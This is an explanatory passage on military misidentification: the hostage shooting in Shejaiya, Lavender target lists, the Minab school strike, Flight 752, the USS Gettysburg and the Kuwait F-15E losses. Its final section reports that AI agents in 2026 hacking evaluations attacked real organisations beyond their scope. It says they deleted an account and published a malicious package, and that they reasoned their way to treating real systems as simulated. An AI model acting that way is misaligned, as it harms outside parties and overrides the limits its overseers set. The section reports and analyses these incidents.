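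In January 2022 Austin gave his department 90 days to produce a plan for reducing civilian harm. The Pentagon published its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan that August. The plan covered all kinds of operations, while Said's recommendations had applied only to rushed defensive strikes. It set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train forces and study past mistakes. It also called for better information about civilians and for measures against misidentifying targets, including red teams to counter cognitive bias.

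These measures addressed several of the critics' complaints. A strike cell with specialists on civilian life might have known where the aid group worked, and a permanent centre could compare errors across many strikes, which a single inquiry cannot do. Congress wrote the centre into law in December 2022, and a year later the department put much of the plan into a standing instruction.

The plan depended heavily on support from defence secretaries. In March 2025, under Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon moved to close both the centre and the office that handled civilian-harm policy. Because the law required the centre, only Congress could abolish it, but Hegseth could remove most of its staff and work without a vote. It is unclear how much of that work continued into 2026. Without specialists to run them, the checks on misidentification would again depend on individual commanders, who in August 2021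 had no procedure for hearing doubts.

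## A discounted white flag and target lists made by software

The strike cell in Kabul mistook a harmless man's errands for a plot. Other people have died because soldiers disbelieved a true sign that they were harmless, or because officers trusted a wrong database label. Israeli soldiers in Gaza discounted several calls for help in the days before they killed three Israeli hostages in December 2023. Israeli intelligence officers later said that software called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. In February 2026, an old database entry put an Iranian girls' school on an American target list.

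### Three hostages in Shejaiya

On 15 December 2023, an Israeli soldier in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, saw three figures, judged them a threat and fired. He killed two, and the third fled. The three were Yotam Haim, Alon Shamriz and Samer Talalka, whom gunmen had abducted during the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October.

*The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023) gives the IDF's account of what happened next. Commanders ordered their men to hold fire while they identified the third figure. About 15 minutes later the battalion commander heard someone shouting for help in Hebrew. He repeated the order and called out in Hebrew for the man to come towards the soldiers. The man came out of a building, and two soldiers who had not heard the order over the noise of a tank shot him dead.

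The hostages were shirtless, and one was waving a white flag. According to the army, he was hard to see from where the first soldier fired, so the findings don't establish whether that soldier saw the flag and dismissed it or never saw it.

The evidence that soldiers disbelieved true signs is much clearer for the five days before the shooting.

| Date | Sign | Why soldiers read it as a trap |
|---|---|---|
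| 10 December | A note with the Hebrew word for "help" at a tunnel exit | A Hamas operative's identity card lay beside it |
| 10 December | Cries of "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew from inside a building, during a battle | Engineers suspected explosives in the building, and fighters had lured soldiers into buildings before |
| 14 December | "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" on a building 200 metres from where the men later died | Nearby stood blue barrels of a kind common in booby-trapped areas |

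After hearing the cries, the soldiers withdrew and directed helicopter and tank fire at the building. The hostages survived and probably escaped once their captors were dead. A camera on an army dog killed in the battle had recorded their voices, and soldiers later recovered it. The hostages had written their signs with leftover food, according to the BBC's *Hostages shot by IDF put out 'SOS' sign written with leftover food*.

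The soldiers had reasons not to treat civilian clothes or empty hands as strong evidence that someone was harmless. In The Times of Israel's *IDF didn't consider hostages could be walking around warzone*, the military said that the only people its troops had seen in civilian clothes in the area were Hamas operatives, often unarmed, who picked up weapons left in buildings, fired, and moved on without them. Several people who looked like unarmed civilians had turned out to be suicide bombers.

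However, the claim that everyone in civilian clothes was an operative depends partly on how soldiers classified the people they had already shot. On 15 December, the army sent the dead men's bodies to Israel for examination because somebody suspected they were hostages. The army would probably have been less likely to examine the bodies of unarmed Palestinians killed in the same way. If soldiers recorded those Palestinians as operatives, the records would have seemed to confirm the claim.

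### Why a sign that can be faked still counts

If soldiers dismiss every sign of innocence because an enemy could fake it, no evidence can clear anyone. They may suspect that a man waving a white flag is luring them into a trap, yet assume that a man without one has not surrendered. Even a cry for help in fluent Hebrew would seem to them like a more convincing lure.

This reasoning wrongly treats "a fighter could do this" as if it meant "a fighter is as likely to do this as a harmless person". Only the second claim would make the sign worthless. Suppose, as an invented example, that soldiers believe 5 per cent of the people who come out of the ruins are harmless, and that a harmless person waves a white flag 80 per cent of the time and a fighter 4 per cent of the time. Seeing a flag raises the chance that the person is harmless from 5 to 51 per cent. If fighters wave flags 40 per cent of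 the time, the chance rises only to about 10 per cent. It stays at 5 per cent only if fighters wave flags as often as harmless people do.

Several real lures justified caution in Shejaiya, but they were far from showing that Hamas called for help in Hebrew as often as hostages did. Bare chests were a harder signal to fake and strong evidence against a suicide bomber, because a man without a shirt can't hide an explosive vest under it. The sign that mentioned three hostages was 200 metres away, and exactly three men appeared the next day. The published findings do not establish whether the soldier who fired knew about that sign.

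American commanders had faced the same argument over Iran Air 655, since an attacker could have sent the airliner's civil transponder code.

A sign can also be useful without proving innocence, because soldiers often have options besides shooting or trusting the person. They can stay behind cover, shout, and make the person stop at a distance. Even if a flag raises the chance that someone is harmless to only 10 per cent, that can be enough to justify waiting, provided nobody is in immediate danger. Lieutenant General Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, similarly said that without an immediate threat or a clear enemy, soldiers need "a moment of examination before firing", and that these three men had not moved threateningly.

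The battalion commander did almost exactly this with the third hostage. He thought the shouting might be genuine and found a way to test it. The man still died because word did not reach two of the commander's soldiers, much as the warning about children in Kabul apparently never reached the drone's operators.

### The army's conclusions

The army found that senior commanders knew there were hostages in Shejaiya and had prevented strikes on places where they suspected hostages were held. They had special forces ready in case troops identified a building with hostages inside. But they had no intelligence about the buildings where these three had been, and the troops had "insufficient awareness" that hostages might walk up to them. A soldier who has never considered this possibility will take a shirtless man calling in Hebrew for something other than a hostage.

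Halevi concluded that the shooting "should not have occurred" and that the army could have prevented it. He also said that the soldiers had acted without malice and had done what they believed was right at that moment. The Washington Times (2023) reported officials as saying that the soldiers had violated the rules of engagement, a phrase that does not appear in the published findings. Halevi had already told troops that they were "absolutely not" to shoot people who surrender, but that rule does not protect a man whose surrender looks like a trick. His more practical orders were to teach soldiers where hostages might be and what they looked like, and to improve the flow of reports between the field and the command responsible for hostages.

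### Lavender

Software can also label a person as an enemy before any soldier sees him. The best-known account is Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister publication, Local Call. *‘Lavender’* relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and used AI to generate targets. It identifies them only by an initial, so outsiders cannot check who they are or how much each saw.

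According to these officers, engineers gave Lavender data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an allied armed group. The software learned which characteristics these people shared and searched for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's population. It gave almost every person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely he was to be a militant. People who scored above a threshold, which officers could change, became potential targets. At the peak, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, including low-ranking members.

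The claimed error rate was about 10 per cent, based on officers' hand checks of whether several hundred of the software's results correctly identified a link to Hamas. After these checks, the army approved sweeping use of the lists. If the error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked.

The figure is less informative than it looks because it depends on who counted as a member. One officer said the training data had included civil defence workers. If the officers who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification. When commanders broadened the definition, police officers and civil defence workers began to appear on the list.

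Other errors came from linking data to the wrong person. Lavender sometimes marked people who had the same name as a militant or were using a phone that had once belonged to one, so a phone's new owner could be marked even when the phone's history was accurate.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was male (Longreads, 2024, quoting the article). The officers assumed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so they treated a female target as a mistake. This check could catch the error if a militant's phone had passed to his wife, but not if it had passed to his brother. At that speed, one officer could have checked all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

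In this account, the officer approving a target could do little more than the "warm body" that the US Army psychologist John Hawley criticised in Patriot batteries. The army did not require officers to find out why the software had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. They could disagree with the list only about the target's sex.

A mistake about one man also endangered other people. The Conversation noted that another system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when someone on the list came home, often to his family.

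### The army's denial

The Israeli army rejected the central claims, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person was one. It described the system as a database that analysts used to compare intelligence from different sources, and said it was not a list of people forces could attack. Its directives required an analyst to examine each target independently and verify that attacking it was lawful.

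The denial conflicts with the officers' accounts on what the software did and on whether analysts really examined each target. A directive requiring a careful check is weak evidence that officers carried it out in the first weeks of the war, when they were under pressure to find targets. But six officers could not have known how every unit used the lists. The word "database" also settles little, since a database can contain scores produced by a model.

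Later reporting has weakened the first part of the denial. In April 2024 the Guardian reported on a recorded 2023 talk by a colonel who led AI work in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described using machine learning in the 2021 fighting to identify unknown members of Hamas based on known ones. He stressed that people, not algorithms, made the final decisions. In December 2024 the New York Times, after interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that the army had used AI on a vast scale to find new targets after it had used up its prewar list.

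The army therefore very likely used software to suggest which people were militants. The 10 per cent error rate and the 20 seconds have much weaker support, because they still rest mainly on Abraham's sources. Even if both figures are right, nobody outside the army can work out how many people died because of a wrong label, since Lavender marked more people than the army attacked.

### The school in Minab

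On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026), from Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, reports that the group identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media put the total at 182.

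The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so this account comes mostly from unnamed officials, who broadly agree on how the building got onto the target list. It had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies US forces with intelligence on foreign militaries, still listed it as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command used that entry to produce the target coordinates, according to The New York Times (2026).

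There was plenty of evidence against the entry, and much of it was public. Just Security reported that between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off from the base, its watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. Satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

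At least one American analyst noticed changes to the site and recorded them in 2019, officials told reporters for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. The note went into a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so the old label stayed in place.

Some details remain inconsistent. One person told the Washington Post that the building had been listed as a factory, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, targeting officials used images about seven years old that did not show the school. But images from 2018 did show one, so either the officials' images were older than reported or nobody recognised the school in them.

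A label like this becomes less reliable every year that nobody checks it. If 1 per cent of military sites passed to civilian use each year (an invented rate), nearly 7 per cent of labels would be wrong after seven years, or about 70 in a list of 1,000. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Most of their labels may have been recent, but a planner who doesn't ask how old each label is has no way to find the wrong ones.

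Central Command may have had warnings. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported for CNN that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", to supply targets at the start of the war. If this is right, the commanders knew that some targets might be mislabeled, as the school was, and accepted the risk. In July, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) released a letter in which the senator objected that the school had been on "lists of verified targets".

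### What software did

Speculation about AI began within days, partly because the US military was using Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in its operations. In Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed people. According to Gizmodo, officials had also told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause.

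By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said planners had entered the school, with its old label, into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines more than 150 sources of data to help commanders choose and manage targets. The system's recommended targets for the first day included the school. Work on target lists that had once taken staff hours took several minutes. Some people at Central Command also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials could not explain why.

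According to these accounts, people had labeled the site a base years earlier, and the software passed the label on. The accounts therefore do not support the claim that an AI system mistook a school for a base. The reported failure was automation bias, with staff taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound.

That account fits poorly with the bypassed warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites Cohen's sources as saying that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If everyone could see them, nobody needed Maven to flag the problem. Both accounts could be true if senior commanders waived the alerts and the staff who later worked in Maven never saw them.

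The role of language models is the least certain. The Decoder repeated earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets. No published evidence shows that Claude selected or ranked the school.

Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike it added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to rule it out. Someone familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies. This is the right kind of check, provided the software can access evidence outside the targeting database, because a program that searched only the main database would have missed the analyst's 2019 note.

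### The missing reviewers

By the start of the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the civilian-harm teams that the Pentagon built up after the Kabul strike by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, according to the Los Angeles Times. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No specialist reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had chosen not to involve one. Such reviews were not compulsory, but they had become routine.

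The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake. It might well have, because these specialists map the civilian surroundings of a target, and there was a fence, a football pitch and a website for them to find. But one person could not have examined 1,000 sites in the time available, so restoring the review would also have required more staff or a slower start to the war.

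In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The finding does not require that anyone intended to hit a school. The mission's report, which accused the United States of an indiscriminate attack, is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

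The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump told Fox News in July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. Cohen reported that the investigating officer had submitted findings to Central Command in April. An American official told him that the delay was needed to examine failures going back years. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited sources who said officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. Congress was considering provisions to force its release.

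## Later shootdowns: Flight 752, USS Gettysburg and the F-15s over Kuwait

By 2020, any air defence commander could read the inquiries into USS Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, which had called for displays that show whether an aircraft is climbing, better links between batteries and their headquarters, and identification equipment that works. Air defenders have since made similar mistakes. In January 2020 an Iranian missile crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner outside Tehran. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a jet from the aircraft carrier it was protecting, and in March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American fighters.

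### An airliner that seemed to come from Iraq

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran's Imam Khomeini airport at 06:12 on 8 January 2020. About three minutes later, a crew from Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired two missiles at it. The Boeing 737 crashed at 06:18, killing all 176 people on board.

Four hours earlier, Iran had fired about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq housing US troops, in retaliation for the American drone strike that killed General Qassem Soleimani. Iranian commanders expected a counterattack, so they moved mobile launchers around Tehran and put the crews on the highest alert. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who led the Guards' aerospace force, later said that the air defence network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times and warned every unit. The warnings were false, since the United States did not strike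 back that night, but they led the crews to expect cruise missiles.

Iran's accident investigators published their final report in March 2021, and AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure* reproduces long extracts from it. Canada, which lost 55 citizens, published its own analysis that June in Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). The Canadian team could use classified intelligence but had no access to the crash site, the witnesses or the missile unit's recorders. Both governments accept that the operator probably took the airliner for a hostile target, and that a misaligned radar contributed to his mistake.

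The launcher was an SA-15, also called a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles. Its radar measures a contact's direction relative to the vehicle, so the system needs a correct north setting to show where the contact is coming from. If that setting is off by 105 degrees, every contact appears on the screen 105 degrees from its true direction. An aircraft to the southeast, where the airport lay, appears in the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

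The error also changed the aircraft's apparent course. Iran's interim *Factual Report* of July 2020 said the error added 107 degrees to every direction the operator saw. Binnie (2020), who covered the interim findings for the defence publisher Janes, reported that the Iranian investigators put the airliner's false bearing at 52 degrees. That number makes sense as a course, because an aircraft flying northwest on about 305 degrees would appear to be flying on 412, which is 52 after subtracting a full circle. To the operator, the aircraft therefore appeared to be flying northeast, as a missile from Iraq to Tehran would.

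A wrong north setting does not, however, change the contact's distance, speed or height, so an airliner that has just taken off still registers as climbing. Missile experts told the Canadian team that the misalignment should not have affected how the operator saw the aircraft's speed or vertical movement, although the team did not know how precisely this version of the SA-15 displayed height. The crew of the Vincennes also had correct heights on their screens.

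The Canadian experts suggested one reason the operator may have overlooked the climb. Commanders often give each radar a sector to guard. If this unit's sector faced Iraq, the misaligned screen would have placed airliners from Tehran inside it, and the operator could have focused on whatever appeared there. This is plausible, but nobody outside Iran knows whether the unit had such a sector.

### The call that got no answer

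The two governments agree on the times but not on how much of Iran's account to believe.

| Tehran time | Iran's account | The Canadian team's view |
|---|---|---|
| 04:54 | The vehicle moved 100 metres and lost its alignment | So short a move does not normally require realignment |
| 04:54 to 06:07 | The unit was on standby | Hard to believe on a night of such high alert |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detected a target and judged it a threat | He probably took the airliner for a cruise missile |
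| 06:14:19 | He reported the target, but the message did not reach the coordination centre | No confirmation that he ever made the call |
| 06:14:39 | He fired without approval | No information that contradicts this |
| 06:15:09 | He fired again; the system recorded a failed strike | The second missile seems to have exploded, with unknown effect |

Hajizadeh said that the operator had ten seconds to decide. According to the times in Iran's own report, 43 seconds passed between detection and launch, and the operator spent 20 of them waiting for an answer. He was still under time pressure, because a cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second would cross 12 kilometres, the lower estimate of the SA-15's range, in 48 seconds.

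Iran says its procedures required the operator to get approval before firing, so he should have held fire when he got no response. The Iranian investigators wrote that he instead "came to the conclusion that the observed target was a threat". But a call that fails because of a problem in the radio network gives no information about the aircraft. The Patriot crew of 2003 made a similar inference when a Tornado's transponder did not respond, though their orders allowed them to fire in self-defence.

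Hajizadeh suggested that jamming or a clogged network had blocked the call. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought an overloaded system more likely, either because the network lacked capacity or because the people receiving the calls had too much to process. Such an outage should have affected other launchers too, but Iran has not said that it did. An army that requires permission to fire by radio needs a second way to ask for it, especially on a busy night, and Iran has not explained what the backup was.

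The operator had another chance to reconsider in the half-minute between the missiles. The Canadian experts said he could probably have stopped a missile in flight by cutting off its radar guidance. Instead, he seems to have watched the first missile fail to bring down the target and then fired the second.

### What the two reports leave unexplained

Iran's investigators treated the military's conduct as outside their remit. They listed the misalignment, the failed call, the misidentification and the unapproved launch, but did not examine how the Guards had trained and supervised the operator, or what the rest of the crew were doing. An SA-15 normally has a crew of three or four. The Canadian team had unconfirmed information that the operator may have been an instructor on the system. If so, more training of the same kind would hardly have helped.

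The biggest gap in the published accounts is whether anyone told the launcher crew what the military already knew about Flight 752. Iran's one precaution for flights leaving the airport was to require military approval, so that launcher crews would be told about them. Air traffic controllers asked for approval at 05:52, and by 05:55 the flight had permission to start its engines. According to the Iranian investigators, the military-run coordination centre also had the flight plan and live civilian radar data. So somebody in Iran's armed forces knew what the aircraft was and where it was going.

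The airliner could not easily identify itself either. Its transponder was working, but the SA-15's Russian identification equipment, if it had any, may query aircraft on a frequency that civil transponders do not answer. As an inexpensive substitute, the Canadian team suggested drawing the civil air lanes on the radar display by hand, as some countries do with older missile systems. On a misaligned display the lanes would not have matched the traffic, but a stream of airliners flying outside them might have alerted somebody to the fault.

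The Canadian team's main criticism of the operator's superiors is that they had many chances to catch the misalignment. Nine flights had left the airport that night before Flight 752, four of them after the vehicle's alleged move at 04:54. On a misaligned screen, each would have seemed to come from Iraq. If the operator had followed his procedures, he would have reported them, and officers who knew where the airliners were would have noticed that his directions were wrong.

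This depends on the radar having been on. If the unit was on standby until 06:07, as Iran says, Flight 752 was the first departure it could have detected, because nothing had taken off after 05:39. That would explain, better than the Canadian account does, why the operator fired at this airliner and not at the four before it. But it is hard to believe that commanders who feared an imminent attack left a launcher idle for more than an hour. The Canadian team has not published any record of the earlier exchanges it considers very likely, and Iran has not released the unit's recordings, which could settle the question.

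### A lesson Iran already had

Iran considered the risk that its own forces might mistake an airliner for an enemy, and rated it high or very high near the Iraqi border and low for flights leaving Imam Khomeini airport. It planned to stop all civil flights if an air attack began. This plan was weak because air defence crews become dangerous as soon as they believe an attack has begun, and Iran's crews had already received several false warnings.

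Some outside Iran recognised the danger. At 03:40, two and a half hours before Flight 752 took off, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred American airlines from Tehran's airspace because of the "potential for miscalculation or misidentification". Ukraine was not on the notice's distribution list. British Airways had learned of the missile attack at 03:25 and was already arranging to keep its aircraft out. Iran did not warn airlines about the area around Tehran.

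Iran's investigators listed Iran Air 655, the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, among earlier cases. They also reported that the military reassessed the risk after Flight 752 was shot down, this time including the errors that had occurred, and again concluded that the flight was safe and needed no further precautions. It is hard to see what evidence could have changed that assessment. The airport had handled 30 arrivals and departures that morning before Flight 752 took off, and no American missile had come, so an air defence crew needed very strong evidence before identifying anything as a missile. Closing the airspace would have protected the passengers even if the radar, the radio and the operator had all failed as they did.

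For three days Iranian officials denied that a missile had hit the aircraft, and bulldozers cleared the crash site. When Hajizadeh admitted the shootdown, he blamed "the hasty decision of one person". Iranian prosecutors later indicted ten people without naming them or saying what each had done.

### Two jets on their way to land

Gettysburg is a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, with a modernised version of the same Aegis combat system. In December 2024 it ran air defence for the USS Harry S. Truman carrier group. The group had been in the Red Sea for a week and had just launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen. Crew members told investigators that the Houthis replied with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles "earlier than expected".

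Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December, an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other aircraft was approaching the Truman to land. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes what followed, based on the Navy's investigation. The pilot saw a missile rise from Gettysburg and assumed it was meant for a Houthi weapon, but the missile then turned towards him. He and his weapons officer ejected before it destroyed the jet, and rescuers picked them both up.

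A second F/A-18 was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the explosion, then another missile leaving Gettysburg and turning towards them. The pilot accelerated and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire, according to a Business Insider article that Ubirata Online republished.

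The crew had classified both jets as Houthi cruise missiles. An aircraft landing on a carrier and a missile aimed at the carrier both fly towards the ship, so course alone is poor evidence. The jets also arrived one after another, as aircraft returning from a mission do. To a crew who believed a group of missiles was on its way, the second jet would have looked like the next missile.

People in the control room were confused about what USS Gettysburg was shooting at. There were calls for the ship to cease fire, but the crew ignored them or did not hear them. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire incident, but *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) recounts that commanders saw the danger too late for it to help.

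The published findings focus more on the lack of objections before the launch than on anyone who objected. In its summary, quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". Forceful backup means that a crew member who sees a mistake keeps raising it until the person in charge deals with it. The Navy had developed training in this after the Vincennes shootdown. The training may have prevented errors on other ships, but the Gettysburg crew either had not absorbed it or did not apply it under the pressure of a real attack.

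### Broken equipment that the crew trusted

The cruiser's identification equipment had been failing intermittently throughout the deployment. Operators described stale signals, missing replies in the newest encrypted mode, and replies that did not match the ship's tracks. Link 16, the radio data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had dropped out many times in the preceding days and hours. The carrier's radar aircraft had radar trouble too. Until shortly before the launches, the cruiser was also running its main radar with reduced coverage so that its helicopter could land.

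The worst problem was that nobody had properly reported the others. The people on watch did not know the identification system was not working, so they did not realize that a missing response was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

Suppose one in ten of the objects heading for the carrier is a missile. If friendly aircraft fail to answer a query 5 per cent of the time, getting no reply raises the chance that an object is a missile from 10 to 69 per cent. If a faulty system misses half of all friendly replies, getting no reply raises it only to 18 per cent. A crew who think the system is working properly will therefore act as if the chance were 69 per cent when it is 18.

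Even an 18 per cent chance is alarming when thousands of people are aboard the carrier, so a crew who knew about the fault could not have ignored the contact. But they would have had a strong reason to look for evidence that did not depend on the broken equipment. The obvious source was the Truman, whose staff knew which aircraft were about to land.

Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. It had rejoined the group three days earlier and had taken no part in planning that night's mission. The carrier and the cruiser also gave the aircrews conflicting information. A senior officer told reporters that the lack of training together had contributed to the misidentification.

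The Gettysburg's time apart from its strike group probably explains the shootdown better than the identification fault does. Navy officials said that the fault affected ships "across the board", and more than 30 American warships took part in sustained fighting in the region. If the fault alone had been enough to cause a shootdown, the Navy would probably have shot down more of its own jets.

Tiredness is a less convincing explanation. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports the Navy's reminder that the group went through weeks of intense combat under missile and drone threat, but most of that combat came in the spring of 2025, after the shootdown. Stress is easier to establish, since the crew had just been attacked sooner than they expected.

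### The finding against the captain

The Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025. The investigators judged the captain's order to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" and "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. They found that people at several levels could have prevented it. They also found that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with little awareness of what was happening around the ship, and that his team could not help him regain it.

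These findings seem to conflict, since a captain who does not know what is happening cannot weigh the full situation. The investigators answered that he could have understood the faulty equipment and his crew's weak skills beforehand, and done something about both. On this view, his error began well before the missiles appeared. This was a stricter standard than US Central Command had applied to the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado, whom it cleared because they had followed their procedures.

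The stricter standard is better for prevention, because it makes commanders responsible for learning their sensors' limits before they have to rely on them. It is less fair if subordinates hid the faults or failed to report them, and the public cannot judge how much this happened because the Navy blacked out the names and any punishments. Captain Justin Hodges lost command of the ship a little over a month after the shootdown.

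The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. Repairing the software should make the absence of a friendly identification signal more informative again. But the crew trusted a system that nobody had told them was broken, and repairs would not have prevented that, so reporting faults matters at least as much.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

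At about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, early in the American and Israeli war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. One of the pilots was shot down again over Iran about a month later, according to sources cited in CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*.

US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake while Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones (quoted in Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*). Kuwait acknowledged the incident. Neither government said what kind of weapon the Kuwaiti forces had used.

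The next day the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources who blamed a single Kuwaiti F/A-18, an American-made fighter. Two days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that most people still suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery. The official wording fits both accounts, because a country's air defences can include its fighters.

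Later evidence points more towards the fighter. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that experts who examined images concluded that a missile from a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets. The crews' survival also fits a fighter's smaller missile somewhat better than a Patriot, since Patriots killed everyone aboard the two aircraft they hit in 2003. But this is weak evidence, because the two airmen Gettysburg shot down also survived, by ejecting in time.

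New Lines Magazine doubted that a Patriot's software would confuse an F-15 with a ballistic missile. The Tornado's loss is a reason to be less sure, because a Patriot computer mistook that descending jet for a different kind of missile. If a fighter pilot fired, the Patriot's software is largely irrelevant, and the important facts are what he could see, what his controllers had told him, and whether he queried the jets before shooting. No published evidence shows that an AI system was involved, despite the title of the magazine's article.

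Three F-15Es were shot down, which makes a shared cause much more likely than independent transponder failures. If each transponder failed to answer one query in 50, and the failures were independent, all three would fail to answer only once in 125,000 encounters. The shared cause could have been wrong codes, a fault in the shooter's equipment, or a controller who had labelled the whole group as Iranian. It is also possible that nobody sent a query.

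Valduga reported on 24 September 2026 that the investigation was still open and the public had no full explanation. He also cited US Congressional Research Service figures on American losses in the campaign, according to which Iran had shot down one F-15E and Kuwait three.

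## AI agents that breached real organisations during tests in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Nobody died, but investigators had to work out whether the agents had mistaken the companies for part of the exercise or had recognised them as real and carried on. Earlier inquiries had similarly asked whether missile crews knew whom they were attacking.

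AI developers run such tests before they release a model, to learn how much damage it could do. In the usual format, capture the flag, an agent is assigned to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An agent that attacks a real company may have misidentified it, as the crew of USS Vincennes misidentified an airliner. Or it may have known that the company was outside the scope of its task, meaning the limits on what it may touch, and attacked it anyway. Better information should prevent the first kind of attack but will do little to prevent the second.

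### Three organisations and a false premise

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 test runs of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that in six of those runs Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

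The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left a connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look. In effect, they made "part of the exercise" the default classification for everything, much as US ships in the Gulf had initially labelled every track from Iran "assumed enemy".

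Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the hidden text in its intended target and came across a real company with nearly the same name. In its reasoning, the text that a model writes between actions, it described the site and its 433 users as real. It kept attacking in all four runs and deleted a user's account in one. It explained that the company must belong to the exercise because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it.

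Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model later entered a security company's database. It had earlier noted in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, because it did not recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the websites' identity and because the computers correctly gave the year as 2026.

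The third model, an internal research version, lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down. It searched nearby, mistook a real company's system for another contestant's target and broke in. It later recognised the company and stopped.

In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models, which had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. It also noted that the newest model was the one that stopped. In September Anthropic (2026) withdrew its claim about what the models had believed, because the only evidence was the models' own statements, and now saw biased reasoning and recklessness in the models' conduct.

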